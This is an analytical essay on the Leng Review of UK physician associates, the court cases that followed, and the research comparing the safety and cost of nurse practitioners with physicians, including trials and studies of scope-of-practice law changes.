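The limit on seeing undifferentiated patients, those whose problem nobody has yet diagnosed, affects PAs' daily work most. Leng reasons that clinicians diagnose by combining intuition, which comes with experience, and analysis, which they learn through long formal study and need most when symptoms are unusual. PAs get less of that study. Newly qualified PAs performed about as well as new doctors in several areas but significantly worse in diagnosis. This evidence about knowledge is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how many misdiagnoses the limit would prevent.

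The limit also has a drawback in general practice, where many patients arrive with a new complaint. If a GP has to assess each of them before a PA can help, the PA saves the GP much less time.

Leng shrank the role in some ways, but a PA who gains experience and certificates could eventually do more than PAs do now, including prescribe. Nurse practitioners in Arkansas similarly gain independence with experience.

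### Too weak for doctors, too harsh for associates

The government and NHS England accepted the recommendations on the day of publication. The doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), welcomed the new title but objected that Leng had set no national scope of practice. In *The Leng Review exposes "catastrophic failures in NHS leadership"*, the BMA complained that she had left patients "at the mercy of local decisions by employers". From the start, Leng had ruled out writing a detailed scope, and she supplied only template job descriptions for newly qualified staff.

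The BMA had already written its own scope of practice for PAs in 2024. The GP magazine Pulse reported that, under this scope, a GP would triage every patient and choose which ones a PA could see, for example for annual health checks. PAs would never see undifferentiated patients or make independent decisions about treatment.

Doctors also objected to how Leng treated their reports of harm. The BMA had sent her a dossier of nearly 600 comments, about 100 of which described safety incidents that the commenter had seen. Her team read the dossier but excluded it because they could not verify the reports. The campaign group Doctors' Association UK (DAUK) complained that she had also failed to analyse almost 700 incidents submitted by its members. Unverified reports from one side of a dispute cannot establish a rate of harm. But the NHS's reporting systems could not supply a reliable rate either,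 so Leng wanted them to record staff groups.

The associates' union, United Medical Associate Professionals (UMAPs), accused the government of failing to consult associates or weigh costs against benefits, according to Healthcare Management's *Union seeks judicial review over Leng Review*. Its supporters also argued, correctly, that Leng had found no evidence that associates were unsafe, but she had not found good evidence that they were safe either. The two unions disagreed largely about the burden of proof. The BMA wanted to restrict associates' work until there was evidence that it was safe, while UMAPs opposed restrictions without evidence of harm.

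### Courts, regulators and employers up to late 2026

Both sides went to court. The campaign group Anaesthetists United and the parents of Emily Chesterton, who died after seeing a PA, sued the GMC for refusing to set limits on associates' practice. They argued in the High Court (*Anaesthetists United Limited & Ors v General Medical Council*) that associates without clear limits were more likely to work beyond their competence, and that patients who mistook an associate for a doctor might not be giving informed consent.

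Mrs Justice Lambert dismissed the claim in September 2025. She held that the GMC had acted rationally, because hard limits could stop associates from doing work they were competent to do (Healthcare Management, *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs*). The group failed to get permission to appeal and said it could not afford to take the case to the Court of Appeal (Dean, 2025, *Doctors' group denied permission to appeal in PA regulation legal challenge*).

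UMAPs sued NHS England, the health secretary and Leng in August 2025. It first sought a temporary block on the changes and lost. In July 2026 Mr Justice MacDonald, in *Notification of the Judge's decision on the application for permission*, found none of its grounds arguable. He held that employers could use "assistant" at work even though "associate" was still the title in legislation, and that UMAPs had taken part in the review as a core stakeholder. He found no evidence that the government had acted to appease resident doctors. Leng had acknowledged the gaps in her evidence, and he held that disagreement about the weight she gave it was not a ground for judicial review. His order therefore does not decide whether PAs are safe. UMAPs asked for a hearing, and in September Mr Justice Sheldon reserved judgment on whether the case could proceed, according to Fitness to Practise News' *High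 Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026).

Employers were under pressure to limit the PA role, and faced legal claims and complaints when they did. SSLMCs' *Focus on physician assistants* (2025) told local GPs that NHS England had asked practices to use Leng's job descriptions for PAs new in post. Pulse reported that some PAs had already brought discrimination claims against practices over the restrictive scopes written by the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners. UMAPs said that employers were dismissing associates or treating them unfairly because of the review, according to Healthcare Management's *Union loses bid for temporary block on medical associate changes*.

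National rules came slowly. In April 2026 the BMA complained that most of the recommendations had not been carried out and that there was still no national scope of practice. The government was consulting at the time on a law to make "assistant" the official, protected title, according to Pulse's *BMA criticises slow Leng implementation and calls for immediate PA scope restrictions* (2026). Registration with the GMC, voluntary for the first two years, becomes compulsory in December 2026.

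Leng's draft national protocol, published that autumn, would let PAs see patients whom nobody had yet assessed, provided that the PAs work in a consultant-led team and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The BMA called this dangerous and insisted that PAs must not assess such patients at all (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). The BMA's rule limits which patients a PA may see. Leng's draft mainly limits the PA's independence, which saves more of doctors' time but relies on the doctor noticing when a PA's assessment has missed something.

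### How the role drifted

Leng's account suggests how PAs came to do doctors' work without any national decision that they should. When a strike or an unfilled post leaves a gap in a hospital's medical rota, a manager may use a PA to cover it, because the PA is already on the staff, knows the ward and can change specialty without formal retraining. Leng found that some employers had done this without allowing for PAs' shorter training or checking that supervisors had the time and skill to oversee them. No national scope of practice ruled this out, and if nothing visibly goes wrong, the arrangement can become routine. Responsibility for supervision can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. Some resident doctors told Leng that they did not know who should sign off PAs' work and ended up doing it themselves.

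This explanation rests on site visits, surveys and testimony. Nobody tracked PAs' tasks over time, so the extent of the drift is unknown. AAs provide a rough comparison. Hospitals had planned how AAs would fit into anaesthesia teams, and their work drew fewer safety complaints. But there were so few AAs that complaints would have been rare in any case.

A written limit may not be enough, since many of Florida's autonomous nurse practitioners reportedly work outside primary care despite the law. Someone also has to check what practitioners do and be able to stop those who exceed the limit. In England, the GMC declined to set fixed limits and Leng left the detailed scope to others, so until a national protocol takes effect, much of that work falls to employers, who also need to fill vacancies.

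## Safety evidence from comparing practitioners

Leng lacked randomised trials of physician associates, but researchers have compared nurse practitioners (NPs) with physicians in such trials since the early 1970s. These practitioner comparisons show how the same kind of patient fares when one profession treats them instead of another. They are the most direct evidence on whether a task is safe when another profession does it, although in many of the trials the nurses could ask a doctor for help.

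### Why plain averages favour nurse practitioners

The main difficulty in comparing practitioners is finding similar patients, because clinics and hospitals tend to send sicker people to physicians. Morgan, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Factors Associated With Having a Physician, Nurse Practitioner, or Physician Assistant*, examined the records of 374,223 veterans with diabetes and found that physicians' patients were modestly more complex than those of nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

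The same sorting happens in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found that patients treated there by NPs were younger than those treated by physicians, had fewer chronic illnesses and had spent less time in hospital the year before. Within 30 days, 0.8% of the NPs' patients had a preventable hospitalisation, compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients. These are admissions for conditions, such as asthma or diabetes, that good outpatient care can usually keep under control.

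Statistical adjustment corrects only part of the error in these figures, which at face value suggest that patients are safer with NPs. Among patients who came to the same department at similar times, care from NPs cost 30% less. After Chan and Chen adjusted for age, illnesses, vital signs, diagnosis and other recorded facts, the difference fell to 10%. Whoever assigns patients also sees things that the records leave out, such as how ill somebody looks. Random assignment removes recorded and unrecorded differences between the groups, apart from those that arise by chance.

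### The randomised trials

The best-known early trial ran in a suburban Ontario practice from July 1971 to July 1972. In *The Burlington Randomized Trial of the Nurse Practitioner*, Spitzer, Sackett and colleagues (1974) randomly divided the practice's families between its two physicians and two nurse practitioners. The physicians kept 1,058 families (2,796 people), and the nurse practitioners took 540 (1,529 people).

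A year later the two groups were in similar health. In interviews with 817 of the patients, 86% of the NPs' group and 88% of the physicians' group had unimpaired mobility, sight and hearing, and 90% of each group could carry out their daily activities. Treatment of ten common conditions was rated adequate in 69% of the NPs' cases and 66% of the physicians'. Four of the NPs' patients died, compared with 18 of the physicians'. Spitzer and colleagues were right to be cautious and describe the two groups' mortality as similar, because there were only 22 deaths. If the risk of death had been the same in both groups, a difference at least this favourable to the NPs would still have occurred by chance about one time in 15.

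The NPs in the trial managed only 67% of their patients entirely by themselves and asked a physician for advice on the rest, according to data published with *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care* (2002). The trial therefore tested NPs who had physicians close at hand, which limits what it can show about independent practice.

A second Canadian trial, *The St John's Randomized Trial of the Family Practice Nurse*, also found similar physical, emotional and social function after a year. It compared one nurse with one doctor, so it could not separate their individual skill from the quality of their professions. The 2002 review recorded that 37% of the participants dropped out without explanation.

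Mundinger and colleagues (2000) studied NPs who worked more independently. They recruited adults in New York who had no regular doctor, most of them after a visit to an emergency department, and randomly assigned them to a clinic run by seven NPs or to clinics with 17 physicians. The analysis covered 806 patients in the NP group and 510 in the physician group. After six months, the two groups had almost identical scores for physical and mental health, and patients with asthma or diabetes did equally well with either profession. Diastolic blood pressure was slightly lower among the NPs' patients, at 82 compared with 85.

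The trial had weaknesses. About a third of the people assigned to a clinic never came to their first appointment, and those who stayed in the study differed from those who left. The AMA objected to the "narrow population", which California Healthline's *JAMA: Nurses' Primary Care Outcomes Rival MDs'* described as mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women. In an accompanying editorial, the internist Harold Sox called the evidence for treating the two professions as interchangeable "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000).

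Three British trials published the same year, led by Kinnersley, Shum and Venning, studied patients who wanted a same-day appointment. Each enrolled between 1,300 and 1,900 people. In Shum's trial, 83% of patients in both groups said their condition was cured or better. Such trials are informative about sore throats and minor injuries but include few patients whose lives depend on the diagnosis.

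Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has assessed this literature twice. *Substitution of doctors by nurses in primary care* (2005) covered 16 studies and found no appreciable difference in patients' health. It advised caution because only one study was large enough to test whether care was equivalent, and most followed patients for a year or less.

The 2018 update of *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues) covered 18 randomised trials. Nurses probably achieved slightly better blood pressure control and slightly higher patient satisfaction than doctors, and their consultations were probably longer. Eight trials with 36,529 participants reported deaths. About 4.8 of every 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 under doctors' care, a ratio of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values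 reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.57 to 1.03. Because this range includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trials do not establish that care by nurses reduces deaths.

Later summaries are just as favourable. *Identifying indicators sensitive to primary healthcare nurse practitioner practice* (Kilpatrick, Tchouaket and colleagues, 2023) examined 44 systematic reviews and found that NPs' care was equal or better on almost every measure. But faults in the original studies carry over into a review of reviews. *Effects of Physician-Nurse Substitution on Clinical Parameters* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2014) pooled 11 of the trials and described them as generally small, with a higher risk of bias.

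### When "no difference" is weak evidence of equal safety

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To show that two professions are equally safe, researchers must first decide the largest difference they would accept, then study enough patients to show that the true difference is very probably smaller.

Detecting differences in rare outcomes takes very large trials. Suppose that 6.3 of every 1,000 patients die under doctors' care, as in the trials that Laurant and colleagues pooled, and that nurses' care raises the rate by a fifth. A trial would need roughly 68,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The trial by Mundinger and colleagues had 806 patients in one group and 510 in the other.

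Short trials can also miss harms that take a long time to appear. Poorly controlled blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke, and a missed cancer may not become obvious for many months. A six-month study can measure blood pressure but will miss most of the resulting strokes.

Critics of the small trials tend to underrate how much pooling them helps. Taken at face value, an upper limit of 1.03 rules out an increase in deaths of more than 3%. Laurant and colleagues still rated the certainty of this result as low, because the interval was wide and the trials differed so much. Some enrolled people with a particular disease, while others took anyone who came to the clinic. The nurses' qualifications also varied and were often unclear, and in many trials a doctor was available to advise them. The pooled result is therefore fairly reassuring about nurses who work with doctors nearby, but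 much less informative about NPs who practise alone.

### A natural experiment in emergency departments

Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020, after the December 2016 rule let NPs there practice without physician supervision. The patients saw 156 NPs and 1,348 physicians. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026.

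These patients were not randomly assigned, so Chan and Chen used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which treatment a person gets but has no other connection with how that person fares. They used the number of NPs on duty that day. Departments usually set their rotas months ahead, and the rota does not affect when people fall ill. A patient who arrives on a Tuesday with two NPs on duty is more likely to see an NP than a similar patient who arrives on a Tuesday with none. Comparing everyone who came on the two kinds of day, whoever treated them, avoids the bias from staff sending sicker patients to physicians.

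The method uses two equations:

NPᵢ = λZᵢ + Tᵢζ + Xᵢγ + vᵢ

yᵢ = δNPᵢ + Tᵢη + Xᵢβ + εᵢ

In the first equation, NPᵢ equals 1 if an NP treats patient *i* and 0 if a physician does. Zᵢ is the number of NPs on duty, and λ measures how much each additional NP raises the patient's chance of seeing one. Tᵢ stands for the department and the year, month, weekday and hour of arrival, so the comparison is between similar times in the same department. Xᵢ stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, and vᵢ for everything else that affects who treats the patient.

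In the second equation, yᵢ is an outcome such as the cost of the visit, and εᵢ covers the unrecorded influences on it. The quantity of interest is δ, the effect of seeing an NP instead of a physician. Estimating the second equation alone would give a biased estimate of δ because NPᵢ depends partly on how ill the patient looks. Chan and Chen therefore used the first equation to predict each patient's chance of seeing an NP and put that prediction into the second equation in place of NPᵢ.

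Each additional NP on duty raised a patient's probability of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points. A 7% effect on cost therefore means that the additional NP raised the average cost of all patients that day by about 1.3%, because only 18.6% of them saw an NP instead of a physician as a result.

The answer is only as good as the claim that the rota affects patients in no other way. Chan and Chen tested this in several ways:

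- Patients had similar ages, illnesses and predicted risks however many NPs were on duty. The estimates barely moved under 256 different combinations of controls for patients' characteristics.
- The physicians and NPs on duty were also similar in age, sex and past results, so days with more NPs did not have weaker staff of either kind.
- NPs might have slowed physicians down by asking for help. To check, Chan and Chen looked at patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before NPs' shifts usually began, but were still in the department when the NPs came on. Their outcomes were no different on days with NPs.

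None of these tests can prove the assumption, but together they make a hidden bias large enough to explain the results unlikely.

The estimates reverse the impression that the plain averages give.

| Outcome | Average for NPs' patients | Average for physicians' patients | Estimated effect of seeing an NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer (18 minutes) |
| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher ($66) |
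| Preventable hospitalisation within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.25 percentage points higher (20% of the average) |

The last result amounts to one more preventable hospitalisation for every 400 patients who see an NP. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days, but the confidence interval is wide, running from a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower under NPs to one 0.11 points higher. Since about 1.2% of all the patients died, the data are compatible with anything from 28% fewer deaths under NPs to 9% more.

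The estimates apply to patients who saw an NP or a physician depending on who was on duty. These patients were healthier than average, and the study cannot show how NPs would have done with the very sick patients departments always send to physicians.

NPs also asked for specialist advice 11% more often than the average and ordered more CT scans and X-rays. They prescribed fewer opioids, which are worse to give needlessly than to withhold, and more antibiotics, which are often worse to withhold. Chan and Chen interpret this as a sensible response to being less sure of the diagnosis. Even so, NPs' patients came back with infections more often.

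The difference in length of stay was roughly half as large among clinicians who had treated about 108 more cases of the same condition, but the difference in preventable hospitalisations did not shrink. This gives some support to the supervised hours that many states require of new NPs, although it does not establish how many hours to require.

### Findings that the two sides leave out

The AMA's *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* opens with the longer stays and the rise in preventable hospitalisations. Smith's introduction to an interview with Chan, in the AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, adds a cost estimate. If the VHA moved a quarter of its emergency patients from physicians to NPs, it would spend $197 million more a year on care, or $129 million more after subtracting savings on salaries. The introduction omits the confidence interval for the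 $197 million figure, which runs from a saving of $16 million to an extra cost of $411 million.

The net cost also depends on which patients NPs take on. Chan and Chen estimate it at $29 million if NPs took the least complex quarter of cases. NPs raised the cost of a visit by 12% for the most complex quarter of patients, and by less for simpler ones. For the most severe 5% of conditions, which include heart failure and acute kidney failure, they raised costs by 25% and roughly doubled the length of stay.

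Preventable hospitalisations followed a different pattern from these figures. NPs increased them significantly among the less complex patients and had no significant effect among the most complex quarter. For the most severe conditions, NPs reduced preventable hospitalisations by three percentage points, but they also admitted many more of these patients to hospital at the first visit. Chan and Chen suggest that this extra care may have prevented some later admissions. The lower cost is a fair reason to give NPs the simpler cases, but on this measure doing so is not safer. The AMA said in 2022 that the gap in both cost and quality grew with complexity. The revised study supports that for cost but not for preventable hospitalisations.

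The finding with the widest implications is that costs varied more within each profession than between the two. Chan and Chen estimated each clinician's effect on the total cost of a case, including admissions and preventable hospitalisations. Being one standard deviation costlier than average raised the total by 21% for physicians and 22% for NPs, while the average difference between the professions was 6.7%. When an NP and a physician are picked at random, the NP is less costly 38% of the time. That share falls to 28% if the true gap between the professions is twice the estimate.

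The ranking is by cost, so 38% of NPs are not necessarily safer than a typical physician. The ranking does mean that a hospital can learn only a little about a clinician's results from their professional title, which Chan described to Smith as "a coarse signal of productivity". Hospitals made little use of better signals, since within each profession the more productive clinicians received neither harder cases nor higher pay.

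### The nursing organisations' objections

Nursing organisations criticised the study soon after its first version appeared. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* (Brooks, 2023) reported their objections, which vary in strength.

Wesley Davis, president of the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners, complained that the paper had not been peer reviewed, but it since has been. He also said that its unadjusted data did not support its conclusions. That is correct, but the unadjusted averages make NPs look better because their patients were healthier to begin with.

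Davis and April Kapu, then president of the AANP, objected to the small sample, and the AANP stressed that it included just 156 NPs. The study covered 44 emergency departments, though Brooks's article describes it as covering only one. When Chan and Chen widened the sample to 110 departments with 491 NPs, they got similar results.

The objection that the results may not generalise is stronger. Only about 4% of American NPs work in emergency care. The patients in the study were veterans, 91% of them men, and the VHA's emergency NPs were older than those elsewhere. Chan himself told Smith that the results might not apply to primary care.

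The AANP offered two studies in reply. One found that NPs who assessed patients on arrival did not order excessive tests, and the other found shorter stays after a hospital added a round-the-clock NP service for trauma patients. As Brooks points out, neither compared independent NPs with supervised ones.

Chan and Chen's study also compares NPs with physicians, not supervised NPs with independent ones. The AMA cites the results as a reason to keep physicians at the head of the team, but a supervised NP might do better than an independent one or just the same. A legislature deciding whether to require a collaborative agreement needs that comparison most, and Chan listed it among the questions for further research.

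### Primary care, clinic costs and laser surgery

Another VHA study was more favourable to NPs. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025) relies on how the VHA assigns new patients to primary care clinicians. Within a clinic, the assignment depends mainly on who has room and when the patient wants to come. The 2022 version of the paper followed 802,777 male veterans assigned to 7,548 clinicians, and rated each clinician by how many patients needed emergency or hospital care over the next three years.

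Physicians scored about a tenth of a standard deviation worse than NPs and physician assistants at preventing emergency visits and hospital stays for heart and circulatory disease. They also scored slightly worse on preventable hospitalisations, but not statistically significantly so, and the groups were level on mental health. As in the emergency departments, individual clinicians differed much more than the professions did. Patients whose clinician was one standard deviation better at preventing circulatory emergencies had 27% fewer of them.

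Currie and Zhang warn that the result may reflect which NPs the VHA chooses to lead a primary care team. Their estimate also combines NPs with physician assistants. They say these clinicians had full authority to diagnose and prescribe, but Chan and Chen point out that most of the period came before the 2016 rule, when physicians still largely supervised them.

That difference in supervision could explain why NPs did well in primary care and worse in emergency departments, but so could differences in the work. A primary care clinician sees the same patient repeatedly and can correct a mistake at the next visit, whereas an emergency clinician usually has one chance. Easier cases in primary care are a less convincing explanation, because NPs' preventable hospitalisations in the emergency departments were not lower for simple cases.

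The AMA also cites cost figures from the Hattiesburg Clinic, a large group practice in Mississippi. *Targeting Value-Based Care with Physician-Led Care Teams* (Batson, Crosby and Fitzpatrick, 2022) compared Medicare patients whose main clinician was a physician with those who had an NP or physician assistant. The second group cost $43 more per patient per month, or $119 more after adjustment for how ill patients were. The study did not assign patients at random, and the adjustment relies on the diagnoses that clinicians record. If physicians record more diagnoses, their patients look sicker in the records and the adjusted gap widens. Higher spending is also not evidence of harm. And since Mississippi requires NPs to collaborate with a physician, the figures come from the kind of arrangement the AMA defends.

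Fewer studies compare practitioners outside nursing. Oklahoma let optometrists perform some laser surgery, which made it possible to compare them with ophthalmologists. *Comparison of Outcomes of Laser Trabeculoplasty Performed by Optometrists vs Ophthalmologists in Oklahoma* (Stein et al., 2016) examines a procedure that treats glaucoma by lowering the pressure in the eye. In Medicare claims for 1,384 eyes, 36% of those treated by optometrists had the procedure again, compared with 15% of those treated by ophthalmologists.

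A repeat may mean that the first treatment failed, but some clinicians plan two sessions and treat half of the eye's drainage tissue in each. Insurance claims do not show which repeats were planned, and they do not record eye pressure or loss of sight. The difference is large enough to justify a study that measures both, but it does not show that optometrists' patients ended up with worse vision.

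## Safety evidence from changes in the law

Studies that compare practitioners leave out people who would otherwise see no practitioner, although a scope-of-practice law can affect them too. Law-change studies include these people by measuring how outcomes change across a whole state after it widens or narrows a role. These studies also match the choice legislators face more closely, because the law usually removes supervision from NPs who are already working.

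### How a slightly worse practitioner can improve a state's health

In a hypothetical state, 10,000 people have high blood pressure. Over ten years, 30 of every 1,000 untreated people have a stroke, compared with 20 of every 1,000 treated by physicians and 22 of every 1,000 treated by nurse practitioners (NPs). Physicians can treat only 6,000 people. The state then lets NPs practise independently, and they take on 1,000 people who had been seeing physicians and 2,000 who had been untreated.

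| Source of care | People before | Strokes before | People after | Strokes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 6,000 | 120 | 5,000 | 100 |
| NP | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 66 |
| None | 4,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 240 | 10,000 | 226 |

The state has 14 fewer strokes, even though NPs' patients have 10% more strokes than physicians' patients. If physicians had already been treating all 10,000 people, moving 3,000 of them to NPs would have caused six more strokes. The same law can therefore help a state that is short of physicians and harm one that has enough of them, and an average over both may show almost no effect.

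### Difference-in-differences

A state's health changes for many reasons, such as new drugs or a recession, so comparing the years before and after a law can mislead. Comparing states that have the law with states that lack it can also mislead, because the two groups may have differed all along. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the average outcomes before and after a change in the law in the states that made it. B₀ and B₁ are the averages for the same periods in states that did not. Suppose hospital stays fall from 50 to 44 per 1,000 people in the first group and from 40 to 38 in the second. The estimated effect is −6 − (−2) = −4, or four fewer stays per 1,000. The initial gap of ten stays per 1,000 between the groups does not affect the estimate.

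The method assumes that, without the new law, outcomes in the two groups would have changed in parallel. Researchers cannot observe this directly. They can check whether outcomes changed in parallel in earlier years, but that does not rule out the effect of another event at the same time as the law, such as an expansion of public health insurance.

States also change their laws in different years, so a simple analysis ends up comparing Illinois, which changed its law in 2019, with New York, which did so in 2015. If the effect of New York's law is still growing, New York is a poor guide to what would have happened in Illinois without the change. Ahn (2025) explains this problem in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* and instead compares each reforming state with states in the same region that kept their restrictions.

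### Independence for nurse practitioners

*Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) reports the most favourable results. It compares outcomes across states that let NPs practise and prescribe without physicians at different dates. After independence, people had routine check-ups more often and the quality of care improved. Patients with conditions that good outpatient care can usually control visited emergency departments less often.

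Alexander and Schnell (2017), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, revised in 2019, looked at mental health. Many parts of the United States have few psychiatrists, and NPs in general practice often treat depression and anxiety. Between 1990 and 2014, 18 states began to let NPs prescribe without a physician's involvement. For each county and each quarter of the year, the study estimated:

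Deaths = β₀ + β₁Law + β₂Population + β₃X + county effect + quarter effect + year effect + error

*Deaths* is the number of suicides plus accidental poisonings, drownings and other deaths that may actually be suicides. *Law* equals 1 once NPs in the state can prescribe alone and 0 before, so β₁ is the difference-in-differences estimate. *X* stands for county characteristics such as income and unemployment. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes changes common to all counties.

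Across all counties, the estimate was 1.7 fewer deaths per quarter, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.9, so the result is compatible with no effect. In underserved counties, those with fewer than one psychiatrist per 30,000 people, the estimate was 5.8 fewer deaths, which Alexander and Schnell describe as 11% of the mean.

That mean is 51 deaths per quarter, averaged over all counties in a way that gives large cities the most weight. The underserved counties in states that changed their laws were much smaller. According to the study's summary figures, they averaged about 75,000 people and 6.4 such deaths per 100,000 people each quarter, or about five deaths. A law cannot prevent more deaths than would have occurred, so the figure of 5.8 is not believable as it stands. The estimate may be too high because the model uses death counts instead of death rates. A national rise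 in overdoses adds many more deaths to a large county than to a small one, which can make the small county appear to improve. When Alexander and Schnell used death rates, the effect was in the same direction but smaller and less precise.

The study also used 6.5 million responses to a telephone survey in which people reported how many of the past 30 days their mental health was not good. The average was 3.36 days, and it fell by 0.17 days, or 5%, after NPs could prescribe independently. In states with the poorest supply of psychiatrists, it fell by 0.29 days. The effect disappeared when the analysis allowed for a separate steady trend in each state. Alexander and Schnell correctly reply that this adjustment leaves little variation to study, but mental health may already have been improving in some of the states that changed their laws.

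Prescription records from 2006 to 2014 help explain how the law might work. Antidepressant prescriptions per person rose by more than half among people eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but not in the population as a whole. Opioid prescriptions rose by about 4%, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

### Two recent studies of the same survey

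Many states widened NPs' powers a little at a time, which makes it hard to separate the period before the change from the period after. Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, searched state statutes for sharp changes, meaning a major law with no other significant one in the four years before or the two years after. Seven states qualified, but the federal survey they used does not identify smaller states, and the final analysis covered only Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota.

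The study's measure of primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose by 0.027 (standard error 0.015), which is significant only at a lenient threshold. After adjustment for county characteristics, the rise was 0.010 (standard error 0.018) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Total emergency visits did not differ significantly between states that changed their laws and those that did not.

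Fitzpatrick and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than these results support. They write that full practice authority "enhances access to care" and lowers non-urgent emergency use. The claim about emergency use rests on a comparison of rates between the two groups of states, without the difference-in-differences method, and they concede that this comparison cannot establish causation. The Charles Koch Foundation and the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation funded the work.

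Ahn used the same survey but studied 14 reforms, from 2010 to 2019, and found a clearer change in who sees NPs. People with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits to NPs a year, a rise of 46%, while healthier people's visits barely changed. Diabetes diagnoses rose eight percentage points more among people with several conditions than among the rest.

Yet people reported slightly worse health. Among those with at most two chronic conditions, physical health scores fell by 0.61 points and mental health scores by 0.50, on scales from 0 to 100. Emergency visits rose by 0.01 to 0.02 per person per year, and hospital stays did not clearly change. The scores could have fallen even if care improved, because people may feel worse after learning that they have a disease. NPs may also have overdiagnosed or treated some patients badly. Ahn found little evidence that NPs followed antibiotic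 guidelines more closely after the reforms, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The two studies also date the reforms differently. Ahn dates Maryland's to 2010 and Connecticut's to 2014, whereas Fitzpatrick and colleagues use 2015 and 2018. If Ahn's dates are right, nurse practitioners in those states were already independent during some of the years that Fitzpatrick and colleagues count as pre-reform, which would hide part of any effect. The estimates therefore depend on researchers' judgment of when a list of conditions amounts to independence.

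### Comparing states in a single year

*Variation in Patient Outcomes Across Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Levels* (Li, Tahashilder and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.8 million cases from 2019 Medicare claims, covering heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke, joint replacement and hip fracture. It divided full practice states by whether they first require a supervised transition period. The table gives odds ratios relative to restricted states, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means higher odds than in restricted states.

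| State law on NPs | Readmission within 30 days | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced practice | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) | 0.95 (0.93–0.98) |
| Full practice after a transition | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 0.99 (0.97–1.02) |
| Full practice without a transition | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |

Li and colleagues conclude that full authority with a transition gives the best balance, and supporters of supervised hours could cite the last row. But the study is a cross-sectional comparison of different states in one year, with no change in the law, so it cannot separate the effect of the law from other differences between the states. The narrow intervals show only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The two outcomes also affect each other, since a patient who dies in hospital cannot return. Deaths in hospital also depend partly on how readily doctors send dying patients home or to a hospice.

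Comparing people in the same local health care market on different sides of a state border reduces this problem. *Nurse Practitioner Care, Scope of Practice, and End-of-Life Outcomes* (Kosar, Thapa and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study 334,618 nursing home residents with dementia who died between 2016 and 2018. In states that restrict the practice of nurse practitioners (NPs), residents who saw mostly NPs were 0.43 percentage points less likely to enter hospital in their last month than residents who rarely saw one. In states that allow NPs full practice, the difference was 1.76 points. However, residents who rarely saw an NP went to hospital more often in the full practice states, so the larger difference does not mean that those states did better overall.

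A null result from a small cross-sectional study can also look more reassuring than it should. *Impact of Nurse Practitioner Practice Regulations on Rural Population Health Outcomes* (Ortiz, Hofler and colleagues, 2018) compared 77 rural clinics staffed almost entirely by nurse practitioners and found no significant difference in five outcomes between reduced-practice and restricted-practice states. It reported "strong indications" that wider scope does not lower quality, but 77 clinics are too few to rule out a modest harm, and none was in a full-practice state.

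### Nurse anaesthetists and the Medicare opt-out

State governors have been able to opt out of Medicare's supervision rule for nurse anaesthetists since November 2001, and 14 had done so by 2005. Where the rule applies, either a surgeon or an anaesthesiologist can supervise. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) compared deaths and seven kinds of complication before and after the opt-outs, using 481,440 hospital stays for surgery between 1999 and 2005.

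A study of states that opted out of Medicare's supervision rule for nurse anaesthetists found no significant change in deaths there, and recommended that Medicare drop the rule everywhere. Nurses working without an anaesthesiologist gave 17.6% of anaesthetics in the opt-out states in 1999 and 22.5% in 2005. In the other states their share also rose by about five points, from 7% to 12%. The opt-out therefore seems to have had little effect on who gave anaesthesia, which makes the study weak evidence on whether it is safe for nurses to give more of it without an anaesthesiologist.

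The data also show why cross-sectional results need caution. Even before opting out, the opt-out states had adjusted odds of death 20% to 35% lower than those for anaesthesiologists working alone in other states. A study of a single later year might have attributed this existing advantage to the opt-out.

The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists funded the study, and anaesthesiologists criticized it. In *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider*, Hannenberg argued that the billing code overstates how often nurses work alone and that physicians take the sicker patients. Both points weaken the comparison between professions. Physicians' procedures were more complex, and Dulisse and Cromwell also counted every case from certain rural-style payment arrangements as a nurse working alone.

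 These were hospitals that fold nurses' fees into their own claims, so the records do not show whether an anaesthesiologist took part.

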